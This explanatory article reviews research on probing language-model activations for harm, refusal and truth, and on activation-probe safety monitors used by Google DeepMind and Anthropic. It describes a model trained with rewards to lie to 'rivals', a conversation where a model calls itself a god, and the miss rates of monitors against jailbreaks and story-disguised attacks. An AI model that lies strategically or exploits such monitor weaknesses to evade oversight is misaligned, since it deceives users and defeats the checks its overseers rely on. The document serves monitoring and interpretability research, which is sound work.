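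The maps worked best with about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose activations have roughly 3,000 to 5,000. Each domain tended to have its own subspace, but the hierarchies had similar structures within those subspaces. One direction can help show whether a place is in Asia, but locating the place in the hierarchy takes many directions. The results at different levels of the hierarchy can contradict each other. For the Chinese city of Leping, the method gave India as the country but Eastern Asia as the region.

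### Refusal and harm

A model may refuse a request because the request is dangerous or incomplete, or because the model lacks the ability to fulfill it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) used differences of means to compute a direction for each of 11 such categories. In Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to those for missing information or abilities.

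Yet steering along any of the 11 directions produced much the same trade-off. As the model refused more harmful requests, it also refused more harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal, which ranged from citing a policy to asking for clarification.

The directions may be similar partly because of how the researchers computed them. For 10 of the 11 categories, they subtracted the average activation for the same pool of harmless prompts from the category's own average. Suppose the averages for two categories are as far from each other as each is from the harmless average. The three points then form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions are 60 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Two kinds of refusal can therefore have a similarity of about 0.5 even if they share nothing beyond their distance from harmless prompts. Steering along either direction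 would still move activations away from those prompts.

Removing the safety direction suppressed safety refusals, but the model still refused about 30 to 50 per cent of requests in the categories for missing information or abilities. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusals broadly. So one direction may be enough to control whether a model refuses, provided that it is computed from examples of every kind of refusal, but it can't distinguish the reasons for refusing. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) describe refusal as a multi-dimensional cone of directions.

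*Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) trained separate linear probes for 55 kinds of harm in Llama-3.1-8B, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. The probes' directions were nearly parallel. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95 per cent of the total squared length of the 55 weight vectors. If the vectors were equally long and every pair had the same cosine, that cosine would have to be at least about 0.95. By comparison, for eleven equally long vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.5, a single direction would account for only 55 per cent.

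Shah and colleagues also deleted each probe's direction and trained a new probe, which still detected the harm accurately. They took this as a sign that each kind of harm has further structure. This is weak evidence, because deleting the probe's direction in the complaint example also left most of the difference readable, even though being a complaint added only a single vector.

The parallel directions also don't show that harm is one-dimensional. Each of the 55 probes learned from only ten harmful prompts, and all of them took their harmless examples from the same ten prompts in a general instruction dataset. The probes may therefore have learned mostly how that dataset differs from the harmful prompts. They averaged 90 per cent accuracy on held-out prompts from the same sources. Combining them by taking the highest of the 55 scores gave an average accuracy of 65 per cent on harmful requests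 and school mathematics problems from other datasets.

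## Do linear probes find the concept or something that goes with it?

The 55 harm probes in the previous section may have learned how two datasets differ instead of what makes a request harmful. The same doubt applies to most probes. A probe can do well on held-out examples from its own dataset and still fail on examples from elsewhere, for three different reasons:

- A shortcut in the data. Some other property goes along with the concept in the training examples, and the probe reads that property.
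- A misplaced threshold. The direction still ranks new examples correctly, but all their scores are higher or lower than in training.
- A concept that is not linear. No flat boundary at that layer separates the cases, whatever examples the probe learns from.

Training a linear probe on more varied examples can stop it from relying on a shortcut, and if its threshold is in the wrong place, the threshold can be moved. Only a nonlinear concept requires a different kind of classifier.

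### Truth and the word "not"

Marks and Tegmark trained truth probes on simple statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France". Their best evidence that the probes detect truth is that some of them worked on statements quite different from their training data. In the two larger Llama-2 models, probes trained on comparisons of numbers ("larger than" and "smaller than") classified Spanish-to-English translations with over 95 per cent accuracy.

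They also tested whether the probes were only detecting probable text, since true sentences tend to be more probable. Truth and probability correlate at 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities, but at −0.63 for negated ones, because the model's most likely completion of "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the sentence false. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance at identifying true statements on some datasets where truth and probability conflict, so the truth probes were detecting more than probability.

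But probes trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this by approximating the activation for a statement as

h ≈ μ + τg + τps,

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g points from false to true for every statement. The vector s does the same when the statement is affirmative but has the opposite effect when it is negated, so it records whether the core claim is true, ignoring the "not". The vector g supplies the extra coordinate that the exclusive-or proof requires.

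Among affirmative statements, the averages for true and false differ by 2(g + s), so a difference-of-means probe scores along g + s. Among negated statements, the averages differ by 2(g − s). On the probe's scale, true negated statements therefore score higher than false ones by

2(g + s) · (g − s) = 2(|g|² − |s|²).

If s is longer than g, this is negative, and the probe ranks negated statements backwards.

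In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that whether s or g is longer depends on the layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, s accounted for about 38 per cent of the variance related to truth and g for about 10 per cent. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning they ranked the false statement above the true one in almost every pair. At layer 12, the two vectors accounted for about 33 per cent each. In the middle layers, g became the longer vector, and probes trained on affirmative statements worked well on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues had studied only layer 12 of a closely related model, so Poulis and colleagues think the earlier paper's two-dimensional picture shows one stage of a transition across layers.

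The simplest fix is to train on both affirmative and negated statements, which lets a probe find g. Bürger and colleagues also adjust the threshold. Affirmative and negated statements need slightly different thresholds, so they add a second direction that represents polarity. Readings along g shrink as statements get longer, so they multiply these readings by the square root of the number of tokens.

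On unseen topics, this method and logistic regression trained on the same mixture both reached about 94 per cent accuracy. The method did better than logistic regression on 104 replies that Llama-3-8B gave in role-playing scenarios, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. It distinguished lies from truthful replies with 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 79 per cent for logistic regression. On statements joined by "and" or "or", its accuracy was only 75 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for logistic regression.

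### How far a truth direction reaches

Truth directions work less well when the model has to calculate something. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country, which a model can check by comparing two facts. The probe's AUROC on statements about five cities was 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city statements. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two or three.

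Changing the prompt also changes the direction. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each factual statement, the new probes were almost perpendicular to the old ones. Adding the question also helped probes trained on arithmetic classify facts. A probe trained on two-operation sums classified facts only weakly without the question but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it.

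Other studies found different limits. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested the idea that success with negation depends more on the model than on the probe. According to Poulis and colleagues, it found that truth directions carried over well to logical variants of a statement but less well to question-answering benchmarks. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reworded statements so that they kept their meaning but looked less like training text, and concluded that representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance.

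*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reconciles some of these results by proposing that a model has both general truth directions and directions that work in only one domain. Whether a probe generalises would then depend on which kind its training examples lead it to find. The paper also found that the training that turns a base model into an assistant separates sycophantic lying further from other kinds of falsehood, so a probe trained on false factual statements may miss sycophantic lies.

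### The truth or the expected answer

In most training data, the true answer is also the answer the model is supposed to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) separates the two with a game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A last-layer probe trained to predict the bit on prompts from allies then had an average AUROC of 0.006 on prompts from rivals, meaning it ranked the two bit values almost completely in reverse.

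A probe trained on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the AUROC of 0.006 doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. The true bit and the prescribed answer are always equal with allies, so a probe that predicts one also predicts the other. They are always opposite with rivals, which means an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth is an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

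The mixed probe had about twice as many training examples, and since the prompt states the bit, the probe may just read a stored copy of it. These caveats limit what we can conclude from the experiment about a model's beliefs, but it still shows that a truth probe can fail completely while the truth remains linearly readable.

Testing on more prompts by allies would not have revealed the problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes trained under different system prompts. Both were perfect on held-out prompts by allies, but on the same set of prompts by rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which compared eight linear probes for truth, lies and deception, also treats the choice of training data as the main difference between them.

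A similar reversal can happen within one conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, a Google DeepMind team trained a factuality probe on Gemma 3 27B, using yes-or-no questions with both possible answers. When a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a few inverted answers, the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones.

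The team then added opposite-day examples to the training data, which should have removed that shortcut. They replayed a conversation in which an AI talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The probe still worked on general science questions, but it ranked answers about chakras backwards. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78 per cent to zero, so the probe's readings had moved in the same direction as the model's answers. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the readings flipped each time the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect, and a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed little change in any of the conversations.

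The team suggests that the representations adapt to the role the model is playing. The direction may change its meaning during the conversation, or it may always have represented what the current speaker would assert. The experiments don't distinguish between these descriptions, and they cover only a few conversations. Either way, a new threshold would not help, because the probe ranks the answers in the wrong order.

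### Harmful prompts from another dataset

Probes for harmful requests have failed even more badly. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on the last-layer activations of seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The harmful training prompts came from one public dataset and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The classifiers were more than 98 per cent accurate on held-out prompts from the same sources. The researchers then tested them on three new datasets, two of harmful prompts (HarmBench and AdvBench) and one of harmless instructions (Dolly).

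One probe on Gemma-3-27B, trained with harmful examples from ForbiddenQuestions, scored 99.4 per cent on its own data. It detected none of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 1.2 per cent of those in AdvBench, though it correctly classified 89.8 per cent of the Dolly instructions as harmless. Probes trained on a different harmful dataset, BeaverTails, did better but still detected at most 31 per cent of the HarmBench prompts.

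To see how accurate a probe could be from vocabulary alone, Wang and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier with no access to the language model. It counts how often each word or short phrase occurs in harmful and harmless training prompts, and combines the counts as if the words were independent. Its accuracy on held-out data was between 84 and 100 per cent, and usually above 95. Vocabulary is therefore enough to separate harmful from harmless prompts in these datasets, so a probe's high score on them is no evidence that it detects harm. The comparison does not prove that the probes relied on vocabulary.

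In a second, more direct test, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca flagged 79 per cent of the harmless rewrites of AdvBench prompts. When GPT-4o also changed their phrasing, the share fell to 4 per cent. The probe was evidently responding to the way people phrase harmful requests. Probes also responded to individual words, flagging 40 to 80 per cent of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

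When the researchers asked three of the models whether a prompt was harmful, the models judged at least 96 per cent of HarmBench and AdvBench correctly. So these models can make the distinction, although the probes did not find it. Perhaps the judgement is not fully present until someone asks for it, which would fit the effect of the question in Poulis and colleagues' experiment.

The near-zero scores give limited information about how well a probe separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, because each test set contained only one kind and the threshold was fixed. A probe could rank every harmful prompt above every harmless one and still score 0 per cent on the harmful set if the threshold were too high. The ranking here was not perfect, because all the HarmBench prompts fell below the threshold while 10.2 per cent of the Dolly instructions were above it. At least 10.2 per cent of the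 pairs of one HarmBench prompt and one Dolly instruction are therefore in the wrong order, so the AUROC for telling HarmBench from Dolly is at most 0.898. We can't calculate its exact value from the published figures.

### A good ranking with a bad threshold

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose that prompts from a new source have the same activations as the training prompts, except that a difference in style adds a fixed vector c to each. The new scores are

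w · (h + c) = w · h + w · c,

so every score moves by the same amount and the order does not change. Say that harmful prompts used to score between 2 and 4 and harmless ones between −4 and −2, with a threshold of 0. If w · c is −5, harmful prompts now score between −3 and −1 and harmless ones between −9 and −7. The probe misses every harmful prompt, but its AUROC is still 1.

The boundary consists of a direction and a threshold. It fails on the new source because the threshold is wrong, though the direction is as good as before. Lowering the threshold to −5 fixes the probe, and a few labelled examples from the new source are enough to find that number. This works only if we know which source each prompt comes from. If old and new prompts are mixed, the old harmless scores overlap with the new harmful ones, so no single threshold is right for both.

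Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured ranking and thresholds separately. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by training the base model on text generated by its stronger model, R1. The training prompts came from XSTest, which pairs requests like "How can I kill a Python process?" with requests like "How can I kill a person?", so alarming words appear in both harmless and harmful requests. Tsatsos tested each probe on a type of prompt that was not in its training data.

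The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees between base model and successor. Yet the AUROC of the old probe changed by no more than 0.03 in either direction, from starting values between 0.88 and 0.93. One reason is that even a fairly large angle costs little. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with the same spread,

AUROC = Φ(δ/√2),

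where δ is the distance between the averages divided by the spread, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. In the simplest case, turning by an angle θ reduces δ to δ cos θ. A new probe trained on the distilled Llama model had an AUROC of 0.930. A turn of 35 degrees would leave 82 per cent of δ and an AUROC of about 0.886, and the old probe in fact scored 0.897. The other reason is that a probe registers only movement along w. The old probes kept more of the separation than the angle predicts in all four distilled models, which suggests that part of the rotation was perpendicular to w.

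*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reports a larger rotation in a small Qwen model. After reinforcement learning, the direction separating reasoning questions from factual ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.45 with the original, while AUROC stayed at 1.00. This is weaker evidence that probes still work after training, because Nabi fitted a new probe to each model and word counts alone gave an AUROC of 0.99.

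Changing the dataset hurt the performance of Tsatsos's probes far more than changing the model did. Tsatsos set the threshold so that the probes caught 90 per cent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. At the same threshold, they caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, OR-Bench. At their default threshold, they caught 59 to 81 per cent of the toxic prompts but also flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the benign OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful. They flagged at most 3 per cent of ordinary instructions, so testing on ordinary instructions alone would not have revealed these false positives.

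A new threshold would fix only part of the failure. On OR-Bench, the base models' probes had AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.84, while a classifier given only the text reached 0.64. If the scores for toxic and benign prompts were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that caught 90 per cent of the toxic prompts would also flag about 45 per cent of the alarming but benign ones for the best probe and about 75 per cent for the worst. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect whether a prompt looks harmful.

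### Harmfulness before the model has learned anything

A probe that works on a network that has barely begun training can't be detecting a learned concept of harm. In an exploratory post on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace tested this on Olmo 3 7B, an open model with published checkpoints (copies saved during training). At each of 39 checkpoints, they computed the difference of means between harmless Alpaca prompts and each of seven kinds of harmful prompt, such as violence and privacy violations.

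Near the start of training, the AUROC on held-out prompts was already about 0.9 or higher. When a language model rewrote the test prompts in different words, the early AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. It then rose unevenly over training and was high in the final models. Even random word vectors can separate two datasets with different vocabularies, which presumably explains the high early scores. The AUROC of a truth direction for statements about cities started much lower and rose gradually, so how well vocabulary alone separates the examples seems to depend on the data.

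Maruyama and Pace also used the harmless rewrites from Wang and colleagues to measure how well the directions ranked real harmful prompts above harmless prompts of the same form. The AUROC started between about 0.5 and 0.7 and rose over training. This suggests that a trained model's direction carries some information about harm itself, even when the probe looks useless at a fixed threshold.

The seven directions never merged into one, and the privacy direction remained the furthest from the rest. Their similarity is hard to interpret because all seven used the same harmless prompts, as in the refusal study. Directions from the first 10,000 training steps worked poorly on the final chat models, but those from about step 80,000 onwards worked well, which fits Tsatsos's finding that probes from finished base models transfer.

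### When is the concept itself to blame?

Two checks are needed before concluding that a concept is not linear. The first is to train a new linear probe on examples in which the suspected shortcut and the concept disagree. The second is to measure AUROC separately for each source, so that the comparison doesn't depend on a threshold. In Jayabahu's game the first check was enough, because a linear probe trained on allies and rivals ranked every test case correctly.

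If a linear probe still fails on held-out examples of the kinds it was trained on, a nonlinear probe on the same activations may show whether a curved boundary would help. Wang and colleagues tried a network with 100 hidden neurons on Gemma-3-4B. Like the linear classifiers, it scored 99 per cent on its own data and only about 23 to 30 per cent on the harmless rewrites. The network could learn a curved boundary, but the training data didn't show where it should curve. This suggests that the failure came from a learned shortcut rather than a limit of linear probes.

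The hardest statements in Poulis and colleagues' study are a better candidate for a nonlinear concept. For sums with three operations, even a probe trained on them had an AUROC of only 0.59 with one of the prompts. But the models may not have computed whether the sums were correct. Poulis and colleagues used only linear probes and did not compare them with the models' own answers, so they could not rule out that the information was present in a nonlinear form.

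## Do nonlinear probes and fine-tuned classifiers draw better boundaries?

Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network did not help with Wang and colleagues' harmless rewrites. Developers can also make a detector more powerful by having it read more tokens or layers, or by retraining a whole language model as the detector. In the comparisons so far, reading more of the model's activations has helped more reliably than making the boundary nonlinear.

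### From one weighted sum to a whole model

For an activation with d entries, a linear probe takes about 2d operations. A polynomial probe also uses products of entries, like the product ab that solved the truth-and-negation problem. Using every pairwise product takes about 2d² operations. A version that needs fewer operations squares only the readings along a few chosen directions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) mentions a design by Oldfield and colleagues (2025) that applies polynomial probes as a cascade, each with more terms and more computation than the last.

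A network probe with one hidden layer computes m weighted sums, replaces the negative ones with zero, and takes a weighted sum of what remains. Its boundary consists of flat pieces joined at corners. Three neurons are enough for the harmful requests that surrounded the harmless ones, since

max(0, x − 1) + max(0, y − 1) + max(0, −x − y − 1)

is zero inside the triangle and positive outside it.

These probes take one activation as input, but a prompt has an activation for every token. The simplest way to handle this is to score each token and average the scores. An attention probe instead learns how much weight to give each token. It passes each activation hⱼ through a small network to get yⱼ. It then uses two learned vectors, v and q, to give token j a value v · yⱼ and a weight proportional to exp(q · yⱼ), and takes the weighted average of the values. A probe can have several such pairs of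 vectors.

| Detector | Score | Rough operations per token |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | w · h | 8 thousand |
| Linear probe, 46 layers | w₁ · h₁ + … + w₄₆ · h₄₆ | 380 thousand |
| Network probe, 100 neurons | v · max(0, Ah + c) | 820 thousand |
| Attention probe | weighted average of v · yⱼ | the small network, plus a few dot products |
| Quadratic probe, all products | w · h + h · Qh | 34 million |
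| Language model, 4 billion parameters | output of the whole model | 8 billion |

The figures assume activations with 4,096 entries. The figures for 46 layers and for the language model come from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). A probe takes so little compute because the model being monitored has already computed the activations, while a separate classifier has to process the text again.

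### Finding an attack in 900,000 tokens

Google DeepMind has used probes to detect attempts to use Gemini for cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training prompts included attacks, ordinary traffic, and legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. The team trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on validation data.

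Except in one comparison, all the training prompts were short, because training on long prompts takes a lot of compute. The test set also included very long prompts, because a deployed probe has to handle them. The long harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. The team made the long attacks by placing a harmful request before, after or between large amounts of code.

The weighted error in the table below combines false alarms and missed attacks. When choosing thresholds, the team counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

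| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Known jailbreaks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 3.0% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention, highest rolling mean | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 55.4% | 0.2% | 10.6% | 3.71% |
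| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.4% | 0.2% | 10.6% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 2.04% |

Averaging token scores fails on long prompts because it dilutes the signal. Suppose ten consecutive harmful tokens score 8 each and all other tokens score −1. The average is 0.8 in a prompt of 50 tokens, but almost exactly −1 in a prompt of 900,000. Learned attention weights have the same problem, but at longer lengths. If each harmful token gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary one, the ten together receive 97 per cent of the weight in the short prompt and 0.2 per cent in the long one. Taking the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens avoids this dilution, because it gives 8 in both prompts.

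The two linear probes in the table were trained the same way and differ only in how they combine the token scores. Taking the highest moving average reduced the share of missed long attacks from 99.1 to 1.7 per cent while keeping every boundary linear. It also caused more false alarms, because a longer prompt gives the score more chances to exceed the threshold by accident. If each of 900,000 independent positions in a harmless prompt had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, 59 per cent of such prompts would trigger at least one.

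An attention probe with rolling means avoided most of these false alarms. That probe also contains a small network, so its advantage over the linear probes may come partly from a nonlinear boundary and partly from the learned attention weights, while its advantage over the ordinary attention probe comes from the rolling-mean pooling. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, with an error of 2.38 per cent, but took 22 times as much compute.

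Kramár and colleagues describe the rolling-mean probe as better than language models at less than 1/10,000 of the cost. Their detailed results support this only for Flash Lite, because Flash and Pro both had lower error rates than the probe. A more useful result is the cascade, in which the probe handles clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. Passing about 8 per cent of prompts to Flash gave a lower error rate than the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. New kinds of attack remained difficult to detect. When Gemini disguised attacks as stories, the rolling-mean probe missed 42 per cent and Flash missed 21 per cent.

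### A linear probe across every layer

Anthropic's system monitors whole exchanges between a user and Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At every token, Cunningham and colleagues join the activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 into one vector and apply a linear probe to it. They average the scores over the last 16 tokens so that one unusual token can't trigger a refusal.

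Training such a probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to make a judgement while Claude is still writing. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless text and then diverge, one into harmful instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of one half throughout the shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each token t by

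exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ),

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score and the sum runs over all tokens in the exchange. A token that scores 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one that scores −4. The probe can then rate the beginning as harmless at almost no cost, but a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange is expensive. The probe did best with both the averaging and the weighting, and worst with neither.

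The comparison classifiers were language models fine-tuned for the same task, one made from Claude Haiku 4.5 and another about a third of its size. Cunningham and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1 per cent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They tested the detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break Claude's safeguards and whose attempts had not been used for training. The probe let through about 1.4 per cent of attacks, fewer than the smaller classifier and slightly more than the one made from Haiku.

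The probe was less precise near the boundary, where it flagged more harmless scientific requests, even though the refusal rates on ordinary conversations were equal. Its training labels were probabilities from a stronger classifier, a fine-tuned Sonnet 4. Using these labels probably made little difference, since yes-or-no labels from Anthropic's synthetic data worked about as well.

Probes that read fewer layers did consistently worse. One possible reason is that a linear probe reading several layers can use nonlinear computations the model has already done. If one layer represents a and b and a later layer represents their product, a weighted sum across both can compute a + b − 2ab, the rule from the truth-and-negation example. Checking every token also makes the overall boundary nonlinear. Each check has a flat boundary, but the system stops an exchange if any check exceeds the threshold,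 so the allowed exchanges form an intersection of half-spaces, like the triangle around the harmless requests.

The probe and the fine-tuned classifiers also made different mistakes. Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's stopped more attacks than using either alone or combining the two fine-tuned classifiers. In the final system, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5 per cent of it to a fine-tuned classifier. During a month of testing on real traffic, this system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries and used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run a fine-tuned Haiku 3.5 classifier on everything.

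### More layers or more bend?

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, tested bending and layers separately. Their nonlinear probe, a recursive feature machine, starts by predicting a new activation's label from the training examples, giving nearby examples more influence:

f(h) = Σ αᵢ exp(−distance(h, hᵢ)/L),

where L sets how quickly the influence falls with distance and the αᵢ are fitted to the labels. The method then measures how strongly f changes along each direction, stretches the space along the directions that matter most, and fits f again. After several rounds, those directions serve as features for the concept. To combine layers, the researchers project each layer's activation onto its own features and train a second predictor on all the projections together.

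The table gives F1 scores for Llama-3.1-8B. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged cases that are correct and the share of true cases that the detector finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Benchmark | One layer, linear | One layer, nonlinear | All layers, linear | All layers, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (invented answers) | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.931 | 0.939 |
| HaluEval, general | 0.617 | 0.669 | 0.711 | 0.720 |
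| FAVA (invented facts) | 0.603 | 0.614 | 0.620 | 0.652 |
| HaluEval-Wild (risky questions) | 0.651 | 0.674 | 0.619 | 0.628 |
| AgentHarm (harmful tasks) | 0.783 | 0.814 | 0.798 | 0.689 |
| ToxicChat (toxicity) | 0.648 | 0.566 | 0.687 | 0.722 |
| TruthGen (untrue answers) | 0.887 | 0.881 | 0.884 | 0.870 |

Compared with a linear probe on the best single layer, a linear probe on all layers raised F1 by 0.020 on average, while a nonlinear probe on a single layer raised it by 0.003. Using all layers with nonlinearity at every stage raised it by 0.016. The best combination on average was nonlinear within each layer and linear across layers, which raised F1 by 0.024. These averages are crude because the benchmarks differ and some of the gaps are smaller than the uncertainty. Nonlinearity clearly helped in some cases, such as AgentHarm with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, where a nonlinear probe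 on one layer scored 0.850 and a linear one scored 0.669.

On ToxicChat, a version of the language model T5 fine-tuned as a classifier for that benchmark scored 0.772. The best probe, which was linear within and across the layers of the larger Llama, scored 0.754. GPT-4o scored 0.544 when asked directly.

### The judgement a model doesn't put into words

Fine-tuning changes the activations themselves, so in principle it can create a distinction that no probe on the original model could find. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that fine-tuning often just makes an existing distinction easier to access. They gave small Qwen3 models a question, an answer and one criterion, such as a fact the answer should mention, and asked whether the answer met the criterion. GPT-4o supplied the reference labels.

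The researchers obtained each model's judgement in three ways. They let it write a verdict, compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word, or trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token. For science questions and the model with 1.7 billion parameters, the written verdicts scored 0.443, the word probabilities 0.449 and the probe 0.835. (The score is F1, averaged over the "yes" and "no" cases.)

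The gap between the last two can't come from a nonlinear boundary, because comparing the model's scores for the two words is also a linear readout of the final activation, as it was for "queen" and "king". The probe differs in using a layer chosen for the task and weights fitted to the labels. A single direction can cover thousands of different criteria here because the prompt states each criterion, and the model has done most of the computation needed to apply it by the layer the probe uses.

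Fine-tuning the same model on GPT-4o's verdicts raised the score of its written verdicts from 0.443 to 0.708, still below the original model's probe. A new probe on the fine-tuned model reached 0.828, no better than the original probe. But on a second benchmark with a more uniform format, the fine-tuned model's written verdicts agreed with GPT-4o 90.2 per cent of the time, compared with 87.5 per cent for the original model's probe. This was the only case across four model sizes and two benchmarks in which a probe did not score highest. The comparison may be unfair to fine-tuning, because each training example listed all the criteria, while each test example covered only one.

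### When the probe does the work

A powerful probe may learn to compute a concept that the language model doesn't represent. An early layer's activations still contain most of the information in the text, so a large enough network trained on them could become a toxicity classifier even if the language model had never distinguished toxic text from other text. Fine-tuned classifiers are designed to learn the concept this way. This matters to someone who wants to show that a model represents its own false statements as false, but not to a company that only wants a working filter.

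*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests how easily a probe can memorise labels. It compares a probe trained on a real task, such as labelling words as nouns or verbs, with the same kind of probe trained on a control task, where each word has a random but fixed label. "Love" might always count as a noun, whatever the sentence. Because these labels are arbitrary, a probe can score well on the control task only by memorising them. The paper calls a probe more selective if its accuracy on the real task exceeds its control accuracy by a larger margin. For parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than neural network probes of similar accuracy. For the harder task of finding grammatical links between words, the neural network probes were more accurate, and small changes to their design recovered much of the selectivity.

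Critics objected to how the control labels work. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the ideal solution to a control task is memorisation, unlike in a real language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74 per cent on a control task, only 20 points below its score on the real task, although other tests suggested that it learned less on its own than rival probes. A probe can score well on random labels because they depend on which word is present, and the activations contain that information. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) therefore measures how compactly one can encode the labels given the activations, so a probe scores worse if it needs a lot of training data or a complicated rule.

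Control tasks are still useful when they target a specific shortcut. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's experiment, activations from early in a chain of reasoning led to the right answer more often than later ones, so a probe could have done well just by detecting position. They trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. On average, the real probes' AUROCs were higher than the control probes' by 0.28 in Llama and 0.26 in Qwen, so the real probes were detecting more than position.

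*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that intervening on a model doesn't settle whether it uses a representation if the researcher may use any nonlinear map. The paper studies causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. A researcher maps an activation to new coordinates, with some set aside for one variable of the algorithm. They replace those coordinates with the ones from another input, map the result back, and let the network finish. If the output consistently matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap, the network supposedly implements the algorithm.

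Sutter and colleagues prove that for any algorithm and any network that solves the same task, some translation makes every swap succeed. The proof assumes that

- there are at most countably many possible inputs, as with finite texts;
- different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer;
- every output is reachable from some activation at each layer;
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
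- the network solves the task.

Since each activation identifies its input, a flexible enough translation can compute what the algorithm would do with that input. It can then return whichever activation makes the network give the required answer, so the network itself only has to carry out the last step, from that activation to the answer.

The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that first determines the order of the names. With a nonlinear translation, swaps succeeded 100 per cent of the time on new examples, even in Pythia language models with random, untrained weights. With a linear translation, swaps came close to that rate only in the fully trained model. A successful intervention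 is therefore informative partly because the translation is restricted to be linear.

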